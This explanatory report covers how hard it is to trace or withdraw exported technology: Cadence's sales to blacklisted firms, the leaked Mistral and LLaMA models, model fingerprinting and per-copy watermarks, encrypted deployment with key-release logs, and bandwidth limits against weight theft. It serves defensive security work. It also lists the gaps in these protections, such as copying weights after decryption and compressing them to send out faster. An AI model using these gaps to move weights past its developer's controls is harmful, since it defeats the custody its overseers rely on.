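| Customer | Downloads after blacklisting |
|---|---|
| Mikron | October 2016 to August 2018 |
| Huawei | May 2019 to April 2021 |
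| SMIC | April to December 2021 |

Cadence had a procedure for ending business with such customers, but its systems did not block every download. Commerce counted the downloads as illegal exports even though, for most of them, the customers never received the licence keys needed to run the programs. The keys limited the damage in a way that isn't possible with missiles or servers, which work for whoever has them. But keys only help if the vendor withholds them, and the subsidiary's staff had emailed keys to NUDT.

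How quickly a vendor can withdraw a program that is already running depends on how the program checks its license. If it must contact the vendor's server every morning, the vendor can stop it within a day. On a disconnected network like the one in Changsha, a program with a dated key runs until the key expires. If a vendor issued one-year keys evenly through the year and then stopped renewing them, the average copy would work for another six months and the newest for almost a year. A permanent key would never expire, and an altered copy would keep running whatever the vendor did.

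Circuit designs can be even harder to withdraw, because a customer that has one in readable form can keep using and copying it without a key, much as anyone can with leaked model weights. CSCC spent about four times as much on circuit designs as on separately sold software.

Even hardware Cadence had only lent to CSCC was difficult to recover. When one loan was about to expire in November 2020, Cadence's sales director for China wrote that CSCC's projects were using all the borrowed machines and that taking them back without a replacement would be "very difficult". A vice president replied that the first priority was keeping the customer happy.

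### What the rules required in 2026

In May 2025, the US Commerce Department began to require case-by-case licences for sales of advanced chip-design software to China (Jacobs, *US lifts chip design software export ban to China*). It dropped the requirement less than six weeks later as part of a trade deal. The German company Siemens then restored its Chinese customers' full access, while Cadence and its American rival Synopsys were still resuming service (Hawkins, *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal*).

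The deal did not open sales to NUDT, which was still on the Entity List when Commerce settled with Cadence later that July. A program can need a licence solely because of who receives it. Most of the software CSCC received was in a lightly controlled category, 3D991, and some was not on the Commerce Control List at all. A vendor that monitored only its most sensitive programs would therefore have missed these sales.

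Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access also applies to software, but only to software associated with advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, according to Holland & Knight. The rule does not appear to change the treatment of general design tools like those in category 3D991.

Cadence's settlements also require it to have technical controls that can end access to sensitive technology, report to prosecutors at least once a year for three years, and carry out two internal audits of its export compliance, with the first report due in March 2027. The U.S. Department of Justice decided that an independent monitor was unnecessary, partly because Cadence had hired more compliance staff and improved its screening. Those improvements address Cadence's failure to search its own records, but the government will still rely mainly on the company to report how well they work.

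## A Mistral model leaked by a customer's employee

Cadence could stop issuing licence keys, but it had no similar way to cut off circuit designs that a customer could read and copy. AI developers have the same problem with model weights, because anyone with the file and some widely available software can run the model, and can pass on a copy while keeping their own. In January 2024 a customer's copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared on a public website. No account of the leak suggests that export controls covered the model, but a developer of controlled weights would have the same trouble tracing them.

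### The model called miqu

On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. An anonymous user posted a link on the message board 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. *miqu 70b*, a brief description by miqudev, named no developer or licence but gave the prompt format as "Mistral". *miqu-1-70b*, miqudev's file list, shows three versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. All three were quantised, meaning someone had rounded the weights so that the model would run on smaller computers.

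People who tried the model noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Dataconomy (2024) reported that on 30 January one user compared its answers with Mistral Medium's and found identical phrasing, even in Russian. Others on Hugging Face suspected a merger of existing models, or an imitation trained on Mistral Medium's output. The similarity could not rule out an imitation, because a model trained on another's answers learns to give similar ones.

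Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended most of the speculation on 31 January when he wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and distributed it "quite openly".

Mensch proposed an edit to the model's page, titled "Might consider attribution", rather than demanding the model's removal. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company appeared to have no plans to take the files down. Removing them would have achieved little, because within days another user had converted the weights to a format better suited to further training. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* describes a later public model that alternates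 blocks of miqu's layers with blocks from another model.

### How Mistral identified the source

Mensch did not name the customer or the employee, or say how Mistral had traced the leak. He did mention a watermark, a mark that a developer plants in a model. Mistral could have used it to identify the customer only if each customer's copy had a different mark, because a mark shared by every copy would have shown only that the model was Mistral's.

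Neither kind of mark would normally show that an employee leaked the model. Mistral may have learned this from the customer, the leaker or details of the upload. It had also given the model to only a few customers, so it could have phoned them all quickly.

In the discussion under *Might consider attribution* on Hugging Face, one user asked whether compressing the model had removed the watermark, and another replied that the version Mistral gave partners was already compressed. Mensch's wording fits that reply but doesn't confirm it. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) and Dataconomy both call the leak inadvertent, but Mensch did not say in his post that it was an accident.

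*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) independently confirmed one part of Mensch's account, that miqu derives from Llama 2, by comparing the two models' weights. But other people also had Llama 2's weights, so the result does not show that Mistral trained miqu or which customer it leaked from. The evidence for both is Mensch's word. He had little obvious reason to invent a leak by a customer, so he was probably right, but nobody outside the company can check how he knew.

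### Meta's LLaMA in 2023

Meta had lost control of a model in a similar way a year earlier. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a set of language models in four sizes, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. Somebody soon posted a download link on 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". It seems to have tried harder than Mistral to contain the leak. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes Meta's takedown request to GitHub, a code-sharing site, over one user's copy.

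In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how many researchers had received the weights and what Meta had done since the release to track where the weights went (Hawley, 2023). The first question was easier to answer because Meta could count its own approvals.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the model a unique identifier that Meta had put there to trace leaks. Vice, CyberScoop and the senators do not mention the identifier, so the claim should be treated with caution. If it is true, Meta might have used the identifier to trace the leak to an approved recipient, but the identifier did not prevent the leak or help to recover the copies.

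### Why a count cannot find a copy

A stock count would not have revealed either leak, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If ten partners each hold a model file and an employee at one of them copies it to a portable drive, an auditor will still find ten files.

Asking for the weights back doesn't solve this. A partner can delete its file in front of an inspector, and the register will correctly show that the model is no longer on the partner's server, even though someone still has another copy.

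Copying a model may leave a trace. The largest miqu file would take about 65 minutes to send over a 100-megabit connection, and a partner that monitors its network could notice the transfer. The developer would depend on the partner to report it. A host can also make copying harder, but once a copy has leaked, the developer has to recognise it wherever it appears.

There are four main ways to do this.

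| Method | Access to the suspect model | What else the tester needs | Does it identify the recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The weights | The original weights | No |
| Planted responses | Answers to prompts | The secret prompts and replies | Only if each recipient's are different |
| Comparing outputs | Answers to prompts | The original model or its training records, and often unrelated models | No |
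| A different mark in each copy | The weights or the output probabilities | The secret triggers and a register of the marks | Yes |

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines a test's detection rate as the share of true copies and derivatives that it recognises, and its false-alarm rate as the share of unrelated models that it wrongly flags. The false-alarm rate matters most in a wide search. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 public models, one of which is a leaked copy. A test that recognises the copy but has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate will also flag about ten unrelated models, so a flagged model has only about a one in eleven chance of being the copy.

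### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random numbers, and this randomness leaves traces that survive later changes. Each layer of a language model contains many processing units, whose order is random. If developers trained two models separately, the fifth unit in a layer of one is no more likely to resemble the fifth unit in the same layer of the other than to resemble any other unit there. If someone made the second model by further training a copy of the first, the fifth units usually still match.

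Zhu and colleagues turned this into a test. Their program pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairing that matches most closely overall, and then measures how well that pairing preserves the units' original order. The result is a p-value, the probability that two separately trained models would show at least as much agreement by chance. A developer that acts only on p-values below 0.001 will on average accuse one in 1,000 unrelated models. This guarantee relies on assumptions about how the developer trained its own model, but not about how the suspect model was trained.

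The researchers tried the test on the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, and it found all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third as many as in Llama 2's original training. The 69 pairs have models in common, so they are weaker evidence than 69 separate trials. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary further training doesn't hide a model's origin from someone who has the weights.

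Deliberate disguise is harder to deal with, because somebody can rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers, which can defeat the exact test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches up the two models' units by their behaviour. It gave p-values near zero for every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained whole layers, and behaved as it should on 141 unrelated pairs. However, these p-values have no mathematical guarantee. The test can also show which layers of a model came from another, which would be useful for merged models like miquliz.

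Other methods measure properties of the weights that survive rearrangement. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) does this with the attention weights, which govern how a model relates the words in a text to one another. It reports high accuracy after further training, compression and pruning (the removal of less important weights), and far fewer false alarms than earlier methods. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) instead tracks how a model's internal signals change from layer to layer, and also claims that its method works after merging. That would be useful progress if others confirm it, because the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes fingerprints in the weights as typically weak after merging unless their designers planned for it.

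Comparing weights could have settled the January 2024 debate over whether miqu was an imitation. Zhu and colleagues treat a model trained only on another model's answers as independent, because it started from its own random weights. But the comparison would have required the weights of Mistral's original, which presumably only Mistral and its early customers had.

### Planted responses

If a leaked model runs behind an online service, the developer can usually see only its answers. To prepare for this, the developer can train the model, before handing it over, to give fixed replies to a few secret prompts. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) explains that the developer then sends the service those prompts and may claim the model if the expected replies come back.

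An unrelated model is unlikely to produce the planted replies by chance if they are strange enough. If it had a one in 1,000 chance of producing each of ten replies, independently of the others, the chance that it would produce three or more would be about one in eight million. The method in *FPEdit* (2025), which plants replies by editing selected weights, produced no false alarms across the models in its test. Almost all the replies survived when the researchers compressed the weights to eight or four bits each. Fewer survived when the researchers blended the marked model with a clean relative, and the number fell as the clean model's share of the blend increased.

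An honest developer also needs to show that it planted the replies, because someone could search another company's model for odd answers and claim them as a mark. Zhang and colleagues list such false claims among the weaknesses of existing fingerprints. The developer can guard against being accused of this by depositing its prompts and replies with a third party before it distributes the model.

Secret prompts may also stop working once the operator of a service notices them. *Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* considers earlier planted replies neither stealthy nor robust in most real uses. It instead makes the model's word choices follow a faint statistical pattern on certain subjects, so the evidence grows with the length of the text. *EverTracer* (2025) checks whether the model gives unusually high probabilities to text that the developer made it memorise. This works only if the service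 reveals probabilities, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has systematically studied deliberate attempts to erase the memorised text.

### Comparing outputs

A developer that put no identifying mark in its model can still look for similarities that suggest another model was derived from it. The user who compared miqu's Russian with Mistral Medium's was doing this informally. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a measure of how often unrelated models agree, which the user's comparison lacked.

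The tester sends many varied prompts to the suspect, the original and a group of unrelated control models. Suppose the suspect agrees with the original on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 500. If the prompts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tests. But a small p-value doesn't prove that somebody copied the weights, because an imitation trained on the original's answers would probably also agree with it unusually often. This method therefore can't settle the question that divided miqu's users.

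Two refinements use information that only the developer is likely to have. In *Stemma* (2026), the tester uses the original model's scores for each possible next word to design the prompts, and then needs only ordinary text from the suspect model. The method allows for normal changes to the model, but assumes that the operator doesn't detect the test prompts or alter the answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the order in which the original model saw its training examples. Later examples leave stronger traces than earlier ones, so the tester checks whether the suspect model's text correlates with that order. The developer needs a good record of the training run but doesn't need to have planted a mark.

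Neither refinement can tell one partner's copy from another's, because all the copies come from the same training run. Much of the testing also uses models smaller than those a developer would most want to trace. The five base models in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, for example, have between 135 million and 8 billion weights, while miqu has about 70 billion.

### A different mark in each copy

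To identify the recipient, the developer has to make the copies different before sending them. Retraining a large model for every customer would be expensive. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) instead proposes training a set of small weight changes once and combining them differently for each recipient.

Their method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Each recipient gets a code, such as 31020501. Every digit has its own secret trigger, a string of characters unlikely to appear in normal use. When a prompt begins with the trigger for the first digit, the added weights steer the router towards the group of experts that stands for 3. The tester repeats this with the other triggers to recover the whole code.

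An eight-digit code with six possible values per digit needs 8 × 6 = 48 small weight changes, which can form 6^8, or about 1.7 million, different codes. The developer uses only codes designed to remain traceable if several recipients average their copies to blur the marks, up to a number of recipients it chooses in advance.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on five models. They identified the right recipient with up to 100 per cent accuracy when they had the weights, and at least 98.8 per cent when they had only the output probabilities. They report that the marks withstood various attempts to remove them. Other researchers have had little time to challenge these results, which come from the method's designers and were published in November 2026. The method also assumes that the triggers and the unmarked original stay secret. It would not have worked on miqu, because Llama 2 has no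 experts to route between. Mistral must therefore have used another kind of mark.

### Ten partners and one leaked copy

Suppose a developer gives ten partners, A to J, copies of a model, each with a different mark, and months later a model appears on a public site. Comparing the weights shows that it almost certainly comes from the developer's model. Its mark is the one the register lists for partner D.

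Assume that the test reads the right mark 98.8 per cent of the time, that its errors fall evenly on the other nine partners, and that each partner was equally likely to be the source beforehand. Then

P(D's copy, given D's mark) = (0.1 × 0.988) ÷ (0.1 × 0.988 + 0.9 × 0.012 ÷ 9) = 0.988

If the developer had considered D only a tenth as likely as each of the others, the probability that D was the source would still be about 89 per cent. Reading the mark from the weights could make the identification more certain, but the register has to be right. If a clerk sent D's copy to E and E's to D, even a perfect test would lead the developer to accuse the wrong partner.

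Even if the result is certain, it proves only that the public model descends from the copy made for D. An employee may have leaked that copy, as Mensch said of miqu, but an intruder could also have stolen it from D's servers, or someone at the developer could have kept a duplicate while preparing the delivery. Liu and colleagues allow for weights that leave through illicit means. D's access logs might narrow the list of suspects, but the developer would have to rely on D for them. The developer could have given separate marks to D's offices or teams, which takes little work when no retraining is necessary, but a mark can't distinguish between people who use the same file.

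The mark also cannot show who else has the model. Every download from the public site contains D's mark, so if the model later turns up in an embargoed country, the developer can't tell whether it came directly from D or passed through other people first.

Finding D's copy does not clear the other nine partners either. Suppose three of them have also lost copies, and each lost copy has a one in five chance of appearing in public within a year. The chance that none of the three appears is 0.8^3, or 51 per cent. A foreign laboratory that wanted the model for its own work would have no reason to publish it, so the developer would have no copy to test.

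## Model weights run on a partner's machines

A developer can trace a leaked model only if it finds a copy to test, so it has good reason to keep readable copies out of its partners' hands. Laboratories that sell access to closed models, whose weights they do not publish, send customers only the models' answers. But these models often run in data centres that belong to a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the weights must be there for the models to run.

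### Who holds the weights

A laboratory can rent machines from a cloud company and run its own service on them, or the cloud company can run the service itself. Amazon's Bedrock is an example of the second arrangement, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the laboratory behind the Claude models.

According to the *Data protection* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, AWS has a separate account for each laboratory in every region where it offers its Bedrock service. After a laboratory delivers a model, AWS copies the software for running and training it into these accounts, and presumably the weights too. AWS staff own and operate the accounts. Laboratories cannot access the accounts, Bedrock's logs, or customers' prompts and the models' answers.

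This protects customers who don't want the laboratory to read their questions. But it leaves the laboratory relying on AWS's records to track its own weights, much as the F-35 programme office relied on its contractors' records to track spare parts it owned. If an AWS employee copied the weights out of one of these accounts, any trace would be in a log that the laboratory cannot read. AWS may share more with some laboratories under private contracts.

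Whoever holds the weights can usually read them. A server can store them encrypted, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them into memory to run the model. *Security Model*, from the AI developer Cohere, warns that without special protection the infrastructure provider can read anything in that memory. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Bedrock follows a "zero operator access" model, although AWS may store or review prompts and answers in limited circumstances.

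In November 2025 Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Amazon, Google or Microsoft could probably take Claude's weights if a senior executive backed the attempt. In its security policy at the time, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka thought such a team could extract the weights without much difficulty if it had unlimited physical access to the machines. He estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

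Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its security standard to all its cloud sites without exception, but that he could not discuss specific partners. A colleague guessed that people who could log in to the machines but had no authority to handle the weights would find it quite difficult to take them, though he said he was not personally confident of this. Another participant cited a review by the security firm NCC Group, which had found no gaps in AWS's Nitro system that would undermine AWS's claim to have locked out its own staff.

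Habryka's 6 per cent estimate is a guess about motives, and a cloud company has strong reasons not to steal from a customer, since it would face criminal charges and lose much of its business if caught. His doubts about the records are harder to dismiss. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof logs showing who had physically accessed each machine. Clinton had good reason not to discuss partners' security in public, but his silence means outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would learn of a theft from anyone except the partner.

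### How encrypted deployment works

Nvidia calls theft by the owner of the infrastructure the biggest risk for companies that supply models. Its answer is confidential computing, in which the processor and the AI chip keep a program's memory encrypted or isolated so that the machine's owner can run the program but can't read what it is working on. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a laboratory can use this to send weights to a partner:

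1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service. It also writes a policy that lists the hardware, software and settings that may receive the key.
2. The partner stores the encrypted weights and starts a protected virtual machine from a software image that the laboratory has built and signed.
3. A verifier sends the machine a new random number, as in a location check. The processor and the AI chip return signed evidence that includes this number and shows what they are and what software has started.
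4. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects the machine if, for example, the firmware is unexpected or someone has switched off a security feature.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key to the protected machine over a secure channel and logs the release.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts answering customers.

The signed evidence is the attestation. It identifies the chip and its software but does not show where they are.

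Much depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places.

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's account with the cloud company that hosts the model | Easiest to set up | The cloud company, or an intruder who takes over the account, could decrypt the weights |
| A machine that the laboratory owns | The cloud company does not control the keys | The laboratory must build the service, secure it and check attestations correctly |
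| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves that environment | The same engineering work, and some systems offer no lasting storage for the key |

For tracking, the laboratory's own machine seems the best place to run the key service. If the cloud company runs it, the release log is one more record that the partner could alter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret a RAND report on securing weights as effectively requiring the third option for the most dangerous models. A laboratory that followed this advice would want the service to send each log entry to a computer outside the partner's control.

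Companies already use some of these methods. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, protect weights this way on customers' premises. There is less public evidence about the large clouds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design, and Habryka took its recommendations as a sign that the data centres Anthropic used did not yet meet all of them.

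### What the release log can show

Nvidia's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* describes a design in which each log entry records whether the service released the key, refused it or hit an error, along with the key and request identifiers and the policy version. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes a similar record for Cohere's service, with the environment, policy and time of each check.

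A laboratory could reconcile this log much as a warehouse reconciles its stock. Suppose a partner reports that it started the model 215 times in a month, across 200 machines, and the laboratory's log contains 221 releases:

unexplained = releases in the log − start-ups reported by the partner = 221 − 215 = 6

The laboratory can then look up which machines received the other six keys. The partner could start the model without reporting it, but as long as the protection works, it could not load the weights without creating an entry in the laboratory's log. Refused key requests are also useful, because they may mean that somebody tried to start altered software.

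The log records much less about what happens after start-up. Attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, so a machine that runs for three months may appear in the log only once. If the laboratory ends the partnership, it can stop releasing keys, but a machine that already has one could keep running the model until it restarts. Cadence's licence keys, by contrast, had an expiry date. A laboratory could similarly make its software stop unless the machine passes a new attestation every week.

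The most serious gap in the log is that it doesn't record copies made after decryption. Copying readable weights doesn't require the key again, so the log would show only one ordinary release to an approved machine. Whoever took the copy could run it elsewhere without contacting the key service. The log also doesn't cover copies that the laboratory never encrypted, such as a backup made during training.

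### Where the protection can fail

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats the design is meant to stop, including an administrator reading the protected memory and an attacker taking unencrypted weights from a disk. It also lists threats the design does not cover: physical attacks, faulty software inside the protected machine, a compromised administrator of the key service, and side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly through things like timing.

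The exclusion of physical attacks matters because the partner has the machines. Habryka's imagined espionage team would have had unlimited physical access, so this design would not have guaranteed protection against it. The design is much better suited to the more common risk of a cloud employee with administrator rights but no laboratory equipment or executive backing.

Faulty software is a risk even if the partner is honest. The program inside the protected machine has to decrypt the weights, so the laboratory must be sure that it does nothing else with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. They also warn about old versions. If the laboratory finds a flaw in one but forgets to remove that version from the policy, an attacker could start it and receive the key. The log would record this as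 an approved release, though a reader who knew about the flaw could spot the version.

Outsiders have also found weaknesses in Nvidia's implementation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a presentation for the MLSys conference, concludes that the chips protect bulk data but not always the bookkeeping data around it. Exposed bookkeeping data is a much smaller problem than exposed weights, and the researchers still call the technology a major step forward. But they add that Nvidia's proprietary components make the system hard to analyse, so a laboratory has to take part of the protection on trust.

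### What encryption costs

A laboratory is more likely to accept these limits if the protection has little effect on performance. Nvidia tested a large Qwen model on its B300 chips and found that confidential computing reduced throughput, the amount of text the chips produce per second, by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses on the slightly older B200 of about 1 to 3 per cent with carefully configured software, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software.

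Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger loss of throughput on a single H100, an older chip. Measured against the ordinary run, as in the other two tests, throughput fell by about 15 per cent for a small model and about 17.5 per cent for a larger one. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it uses the slower, protected run as the base.

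| Test | Chip | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | B200 | about 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | B200 | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15–17.5% |

Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication. The chip calculates as fast as before, but every instruction from the main processor and all traffic between chips must be encrypted. Software can therefore avoid much of the slowdown by sending instructions in fewer, larger batches.

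If a service needs 1,000 ordinary servers, a 3 per cent loss means adding about 31 more, while a 17.5 per cent loss means adding about 212. The first is probably a small price for protecting a model that was very expensive to train, but the second might make a laboratory hesitate. The lowest figures come from Nvidia, which sells the chips, and from employees of Confidential.ai, so more tests by customers would help. None of these benchmarks tested whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs with one security feature, Secure Boot, switched off.

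### Limits on outgoing data

If somebody does get at the decrypted weights, the size of the file gives the laboratory another chance to notice. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, so this is a realistic size. The time needed to send it out is

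time = file size ÷ connection speed

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | about 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | about 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | about 93 days |

Answers to customers need far less capacity. A token is roughly four bytes of text, so a server that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends about 0.3 megabits a second, before formatting and encryption add to it. A limit of one megabit per second would hardly affect honest use, but would increase the time needed to steal the weights from minutes to months. The limit has to cover the whole site, because a hundred servers limited to one megabit per second each could together send the weights in 22 hours.

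Compression shortens all these times. At half a byte per parameter, the 22 hours become 11. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves could compress weights further than ordinary users would, though it still recommends strict upload limits. These limits cannot be zero, because a server has to send answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) proposes checking whether the answers are the ones the model should have produced, and concludes that this can reduce the amount of data hidden in them but not eliminate it.

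In May 2025 Anthropic listed limits on outgoing bandwidth among the security measures for Claude Opus 4, along with a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. Crouse (2025) also reported the bandwidth limits in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. In a passage reproduced by the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic wrote that it expected to reach limits low enough to make it "very difficult" to steal the weights before being detected. The passage did not specify the limits then in force.

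A limit also works only on the connections it covers, so it would not stop someone from carrying out a disk. It must let the laboratory's own deliveries through, since sending a model to a new region can involve transferring the same terabyte of data as a theft. The partner normally runs the network in its own data centre, so the laboratory would need a contract that sets the limit and gives the laboratory the traffic records. Otherwise, it would again depend on the partner to report a breach.

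### The reported access to Mythos

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, without taking its weights. Anthropic considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks and planned to give it only to a limited number of companies for testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced this plan. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen.

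Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used that person's access and a guess about where the model was located online. IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) adds that the guess was based on Anthropic's habits with earlier models and on details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to Tom's Hardware, the users avoided cybersecurity work and gave the model simple tasks, such as making websites.

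Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment and that it had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems. These statements are consistent with Bloomberg's account but don't confirm it.

Even if these accounts are right in every detail, the group only had access to the model. Nobody in them claims that the group obtained the weights, and a commentator for IANS Research said that the breach involved no "model extraction wizardry". Anthropic could end the access by closing an account or changing a password, leaving the group with only the answers it had already received, but it could not have withdrawn the weights if the group had taken them.

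The evidence would have been in the records of who sent each request. A key-release log would not have helped, because an approved machine would have been running the approved model. But requests made with a contractor's password look like the contractor's own until someone notices an unusual time, network address or task. Fortune reported that the group still had access when the story appeared. If so, either nobody had spotted the pattern or nobody had yet acted on it.

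### The legal status of weights

American export controls have also treated model weights separately from the computing power that runs them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that added model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, but exempted those whose developers had published the weights. A laboratory would have needed a licence to send covered weights to a data centre abroad, unless an exception applied.

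In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would withdraw it and told its officials not to enforce it. But Part 734 of the Commerce rules still contained a provision on model weights in August 2026, so the control seems to have been unenforced but not repealed. The department could presumably resume enforcement faster than it could write a new rule, which gives a cautious laboratory a reason to record where it sends its weights.

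The November 2026 rule on remote access does not appear to restore that control. It covers the use of advanced chips, regardless of which model a customer runs on them. A customer who only sends prompts to a hosted model also doesn't receive its weights.

A laboratory might still need a licence because of who the recipient is, as Cadence did for its lightly controlled design tools. Closed weights sent to a university on the Entity List would probably need one too, even though the January 2025 rule is no longer in use.

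Encrypted deployment makes it harder to say when an export takes place, because the Commerce rules generally exempt strongly encrypted data but not the key that makes it readable. If the government enforced a control on weights again, releasing the key could matter more than delivering the file, and the key-release log would be the better record of the export. It is less clear how the rules would treat a key sent to a protected machine whose foreign owner cannot read the weights.
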